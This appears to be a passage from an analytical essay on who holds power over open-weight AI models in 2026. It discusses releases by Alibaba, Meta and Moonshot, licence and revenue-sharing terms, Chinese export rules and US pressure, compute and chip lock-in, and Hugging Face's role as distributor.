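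Alibaba partly reversed this in August, when it unveiled Qwen3.8-Max, with 2.4 trillion parameters, and published the weights within a week. *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*, also from DeepLearning.AI, calls it the first model of that tier with downloadable weights. The downloadable version handles only text, while Alibaba's own service also accepts images. The article presents the release as an answer to Kimi K3, which Moonshot published in July. The timing fits, although Alibaba may have already planned the release.

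Meta has also mixed open and closed releases. In August 2026 it published the 30-billion-parameter Muse Glimmer under Apache 2.0, a standard licence with few restrictions (Davison, 2026, *Meta launches open AI model*). In September it released the more capable Muse Spark 1.3 but would not say whether it would publish the weights. The open-source exemption in the European Union's AI Act doesn't cover frontier models (Constantin, 2026, *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*). Meta would therefore gain less legal relief from opening its best models than from opening small ones.

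In October, Meta released Muse Spark Open, an 816-billion-parameter model. A few days earlier it had announced a more advanced model, Muse Wonder, which it is keeping closed for security and performance reasons, according to *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (Kitson, 2026). In *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, Lambert (2026) thinks the open model is most likely Muse Spark 1.2 with extra safety training. If so, it was already a version behind at release.

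A developer that stopped publishing weights would lose new users to its rivals, which limits what any one developer can do. Competition offers less protection if several developers decide that giving away their best models doesn't pay. Alibaba and Meta, which are among the most downloaded developers of language models, both held back their strongest models in 2026, though neither has stopped publishing weights.

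Download shares are a poor guide to whether a developer has stopped releasing its top models openly. Qwen's share of language-model downloads rose sharply in the year to September 2026, although Alibaba kept its top models closed for most of that time. The small models that account for most downloads stayed open.

### Different kinds of power at different levels

The right level of aggregation depends on the kind of power in question.

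| Kind of power | Most relevant share | What it requires besides a large share |
|---|---|---|
| Shared faults, technical defaults and values | Base models, with their derivatives | Traits that survive adaptation |
| Prices and licence terms | Developers | No good substitute on easier terms |
| Legal pressure and security risks | Countries | A government willing and able to direct its companies |

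Derivatives can inherit a base model's faults and assumptions without any further action by its developer. This is influence more than power, because the developer may not intend the effect and often can't correct it.

Many derivatives only compress a model or add a small adapter, so they usually still lack whatever the original lacked. There is less evidence that derivatives also inherit a model's political values. The Decoder argues that anyone who builds on a Chinese model imports Chinese propaganda. It cites the media watchdog NewsGuard, which found that many Chinese models repeated or failed to correct pro-Chinese false claims 60% of the time.

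That result concerns the Chinese models themselves, and fine-tuning might weaken the tendency, leave it unchanged or hide it only in some languages. Researchers could test this by putting the same questions to a base model and a sample of its derivatives. The harm from any remaining bias would also depend on what people ask the model. A biased account of Chinese history would matter in a homework assistant but do little harm in a program that extracts dates from invoices.

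Users have also become less able to investigate where a model's assumptions come from. In the sample that Longpre and colleagues annotated, models with available training data accounted for 79.3% of downloads up to the end of 2022, but only 39.8% in 2025. The share of downloads going to models whose developers disclosed nothing about the data rose from 9.8% to 43.1%. Less disclosure makes omissions harder to find before a model is widely used.

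Developers hold the power over prices and licences, and Moonshot is the clearest example. Its licence for Kimi K3 lets anyone download the weights but restricts companies that sell access to models. 凤凰网's *Kimi也要“入关”了？* (2026) reports that such a company needs a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially if it and its affiliates have total revenue above $20 million over 12 months. Moonshot also wants up to 30% of the revenue that Microsoft, Amazon and Google would earn from K3. Its talks with them were at an early stage in August, according to China Economic Review's *China’s Moonshot AI in talks with Microsoft, Amazon, Google over revenue sharing* (2026), but it had already signed similar deals with some smaller cloud companies.

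A fee of this kind partly undoes the effect of competition among hosts on prices. Suppose running K3 costs a host $7 per million tokens, and competition would otherwise push the price down to that level. If the host has to give Moonshot 30% of its revenue, it must charge $10, or 43% more, to cover its costs. Moonshot then earns money from every token without running the computers.

At least ten companies offered K3 in August, most at close to Moonshot's own price of $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. 华尔街见闻 notes that the companies' costs differ, so open weights would not naturally lead to such similar prices, though it found no evidence that Moonshot had set them. The hosts may simply have copied the official price for a new model that was in high demand.

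Moonshot asked for a share of revenue even though it was a minor developer by downloads. Its bargaining position came from K3, which had few open-weight equals for some work. Qwen had about 55 times as many downloads as Moonshot in the first seven months of 2026, according to theCUBE Research, which also describes Qwen's licences as generally permissive. That comparison mostly reflects Moonshot's older models, because K3 came out only in mid-July.

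Meta's licence for Muse Spark Open is also restrictive. Lambert reports that a company deploying the model needs a separate licence if its total revenue exceeds $20 million a month. Products must display "Built with Muse", users must accept a policy on permitted uses, and the terms also cover derivatives and the model's output. Over a year, Meta's threshold is twelve times Moonshot's, but it isn't limited to companies that sell access to models.

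These terms may have little effect on small users. Lambert writes that almost nobody complied when Meta required a similar label for Llama, and that no court has tested the new licence. He expects many people to ignore it and Meta to pursue only serious violations. Large cloud companies are easier to identify and sue, which may be why Moonshot is negotiating with them. Lambert finds that licences haven't so far determined which models people adopt.

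Governments can put pressure on many developers at once. On 16 October 2026, China's commerce ministry proposed adding 23 AI technologies to its list of restricted and prohibited exports, including technologies for large models, agents and computing clusters (商务部, 2026). Until the final list takes effect, companies must register before they transfer the listed technologies abroad or license them for use there.

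China's proposed revision of its catalogue of restricted technology exports exempts technology already made public through open-source releases or academic papers. New open-source releases would get near-automatic licences, according to the commerce ministry's answers to journalists in 凤凰网's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026). *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026), citing an account affiliated with state television, reports that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered within a week to release and license their models overseas.

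AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) explains that the rules would not cover foreign customers' access through websites, apps and programming interfaces. The ministry would therefore supervise transfers of technology that foreign users could keep, but not services that a Chinese company could later cut off.

Early signs suggest that Beijing will restrict open models only lightly, but that could change. In The Straits Times' *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), Catherine Thorbecke argues that Beijing is letting the models go abroad while making clear that it can stop them. Webster's *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (2026), written before the proposal, finds that Chinese policy emphasizes openness and control equally and has yet to settle the balance between them. Officials had also talked with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about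 restricting foreign access to the most advanced models, according to July reporting by Reuters, cited by AsiaOne.

China's combined share is useful for judging this risk because someone who moved from Qwen to DeepSeek to avoid relying on one company would still be exposed to a decision by the Chinese government. Such a decision could stop future releases but not disable saved copies, so the damage would depend on how good the alternatives were. Lambert writes that more than 20 Chinese open-weight models would be better than the best Western one if not for Muse Spark Open and Beam, the first model from the American start-up Reflection AI. Muse Spark Open is still behind K3, which came out three months earlier, but a single American release can make a Chinese cut-off much less damaging well before it changes any country's download share.

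The American government can also affect the use of Chinese models. In July 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he was considering putting Moonshot on a trade blacklist, 凤凰网 reports. On the same day, another official, Michael Kratsios, accused the company of building its K3 model partly by training on the output of an Anthropic model, which Moonshot denied. By mid-October, Washington had not blacklisted any Chinese developer over such allegations or imposed a general ban, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026). It relied on narrower measures, such as bans on government purchases.

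Security concerns depend partly on a model's country of origin and partly on how people run it. Prompts sent to a Chinese company's servers may be subject to Chinese law. A model downloaded to an isolated computer sends nothing back, although any hidden flaw in the weights would remain. China's share of downloads is therefore a poor measure of how much foreign data reaches China.

### Computing power and distribution

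Companies that own the resources others need might hold power even if nobody could exploit a lead in downloads. David Gray Widder, Meredith Whittaker and Sarah Myers West argued in Nature in 2024 that openness alone doesn't make power in AI less concentrated. Large companies still control most of the computing capacity, data and routes to customers, and can profit from what outsiders build on free models. In Economic Policy in 2025, Anton Korinek and Jai Vipra found large economies of scale in developing AI models. They also warned about companies that operate at several stages of the supply chain, because strength in one stage, such as cloud computing, may help them in another.

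Muse Spark Open can run on two Apple desktop computers with 512 gigabytes of memory each, according to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026). Its parameters take up 816 gigabytes at 8 bits per weight, which just about fits. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and would need 1,400 gigabytes even at 4 bits. Anyone may download Kimi K3, but few people can run it at home, so most users need a company with a data centre to run it for them.

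Defenders of open models reply that these models lower the barriers to entry. The many adaptations of Stable Diffusion and the growth of hosting are good evidence for this. The companies that sell access to K3 could compete with Moonshot without training their own model, though they still needed chips and engineers. DigitalOcean, for example, had to choose hardware and adapt its software before it could offer the model.

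Both views can be right, because lower barriers to hosting don't make it cheaper to train a new base model. The gains may also go largely to the owners of computing capacity. If Moonshot got the full 30% from Microsoft, Amazon and Google, those companies would keep 70% of the revenue and pay for the machines out of that share. In the opinion of the analyst firm theCUBE Research, open weights will shift profits towards cloud services, chips and support, which is consistent with Moonshot's proposed terms.

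Download shares reveal little about this kind of power. Nvidia's models had only about 1.5% of the downloads in Lambert and Brand's data, but the company is the leading supplier of the chips that other developers use. theCUBE Research argues that Nvidia can use its Nemotron models to draw developers towards CUDA, its software for programming those chips. A company that adopts an open model to avoid depending on a closed one might then find that its system runs well only on Nvidia's chips.

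This form of lock-in has limits. Meta says Muse Spark Open is optimised for AMD, Apple, Intel and Nvidia chips, so users of a popular model may have a choice of hardware. Developers training a large model probably have less choice, because they need thousands of chips that work together. Governments can also use developers' dependence on chips. American export controls restrict China's access to the most advanced chips, and AsiaOne credits the controls with helping to keep Anthropic and OpenAI ahead, though Chinese companies are finding ways around the restrictions.

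Developers from every country also share a distributor, Hugging Face, whose Hub they use to reach the same public. The site's owner decides how search works, which models to promote and what usage data to publish. If Nvidia completes its purchase of Hugging Face, AMD will be distributing models that demonstrate its chips through a site owned by its main competitor.

Large developers could probably manage without the Hub. Meta also offers the weights of Muse Spark Open through Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and Chinese developers can use ModelScope. A hobbyist with a fine-tuned image generator has no such arrangement with a cloud company. The thousands of small contributors who make development look decentralised may depend most on the Hub.
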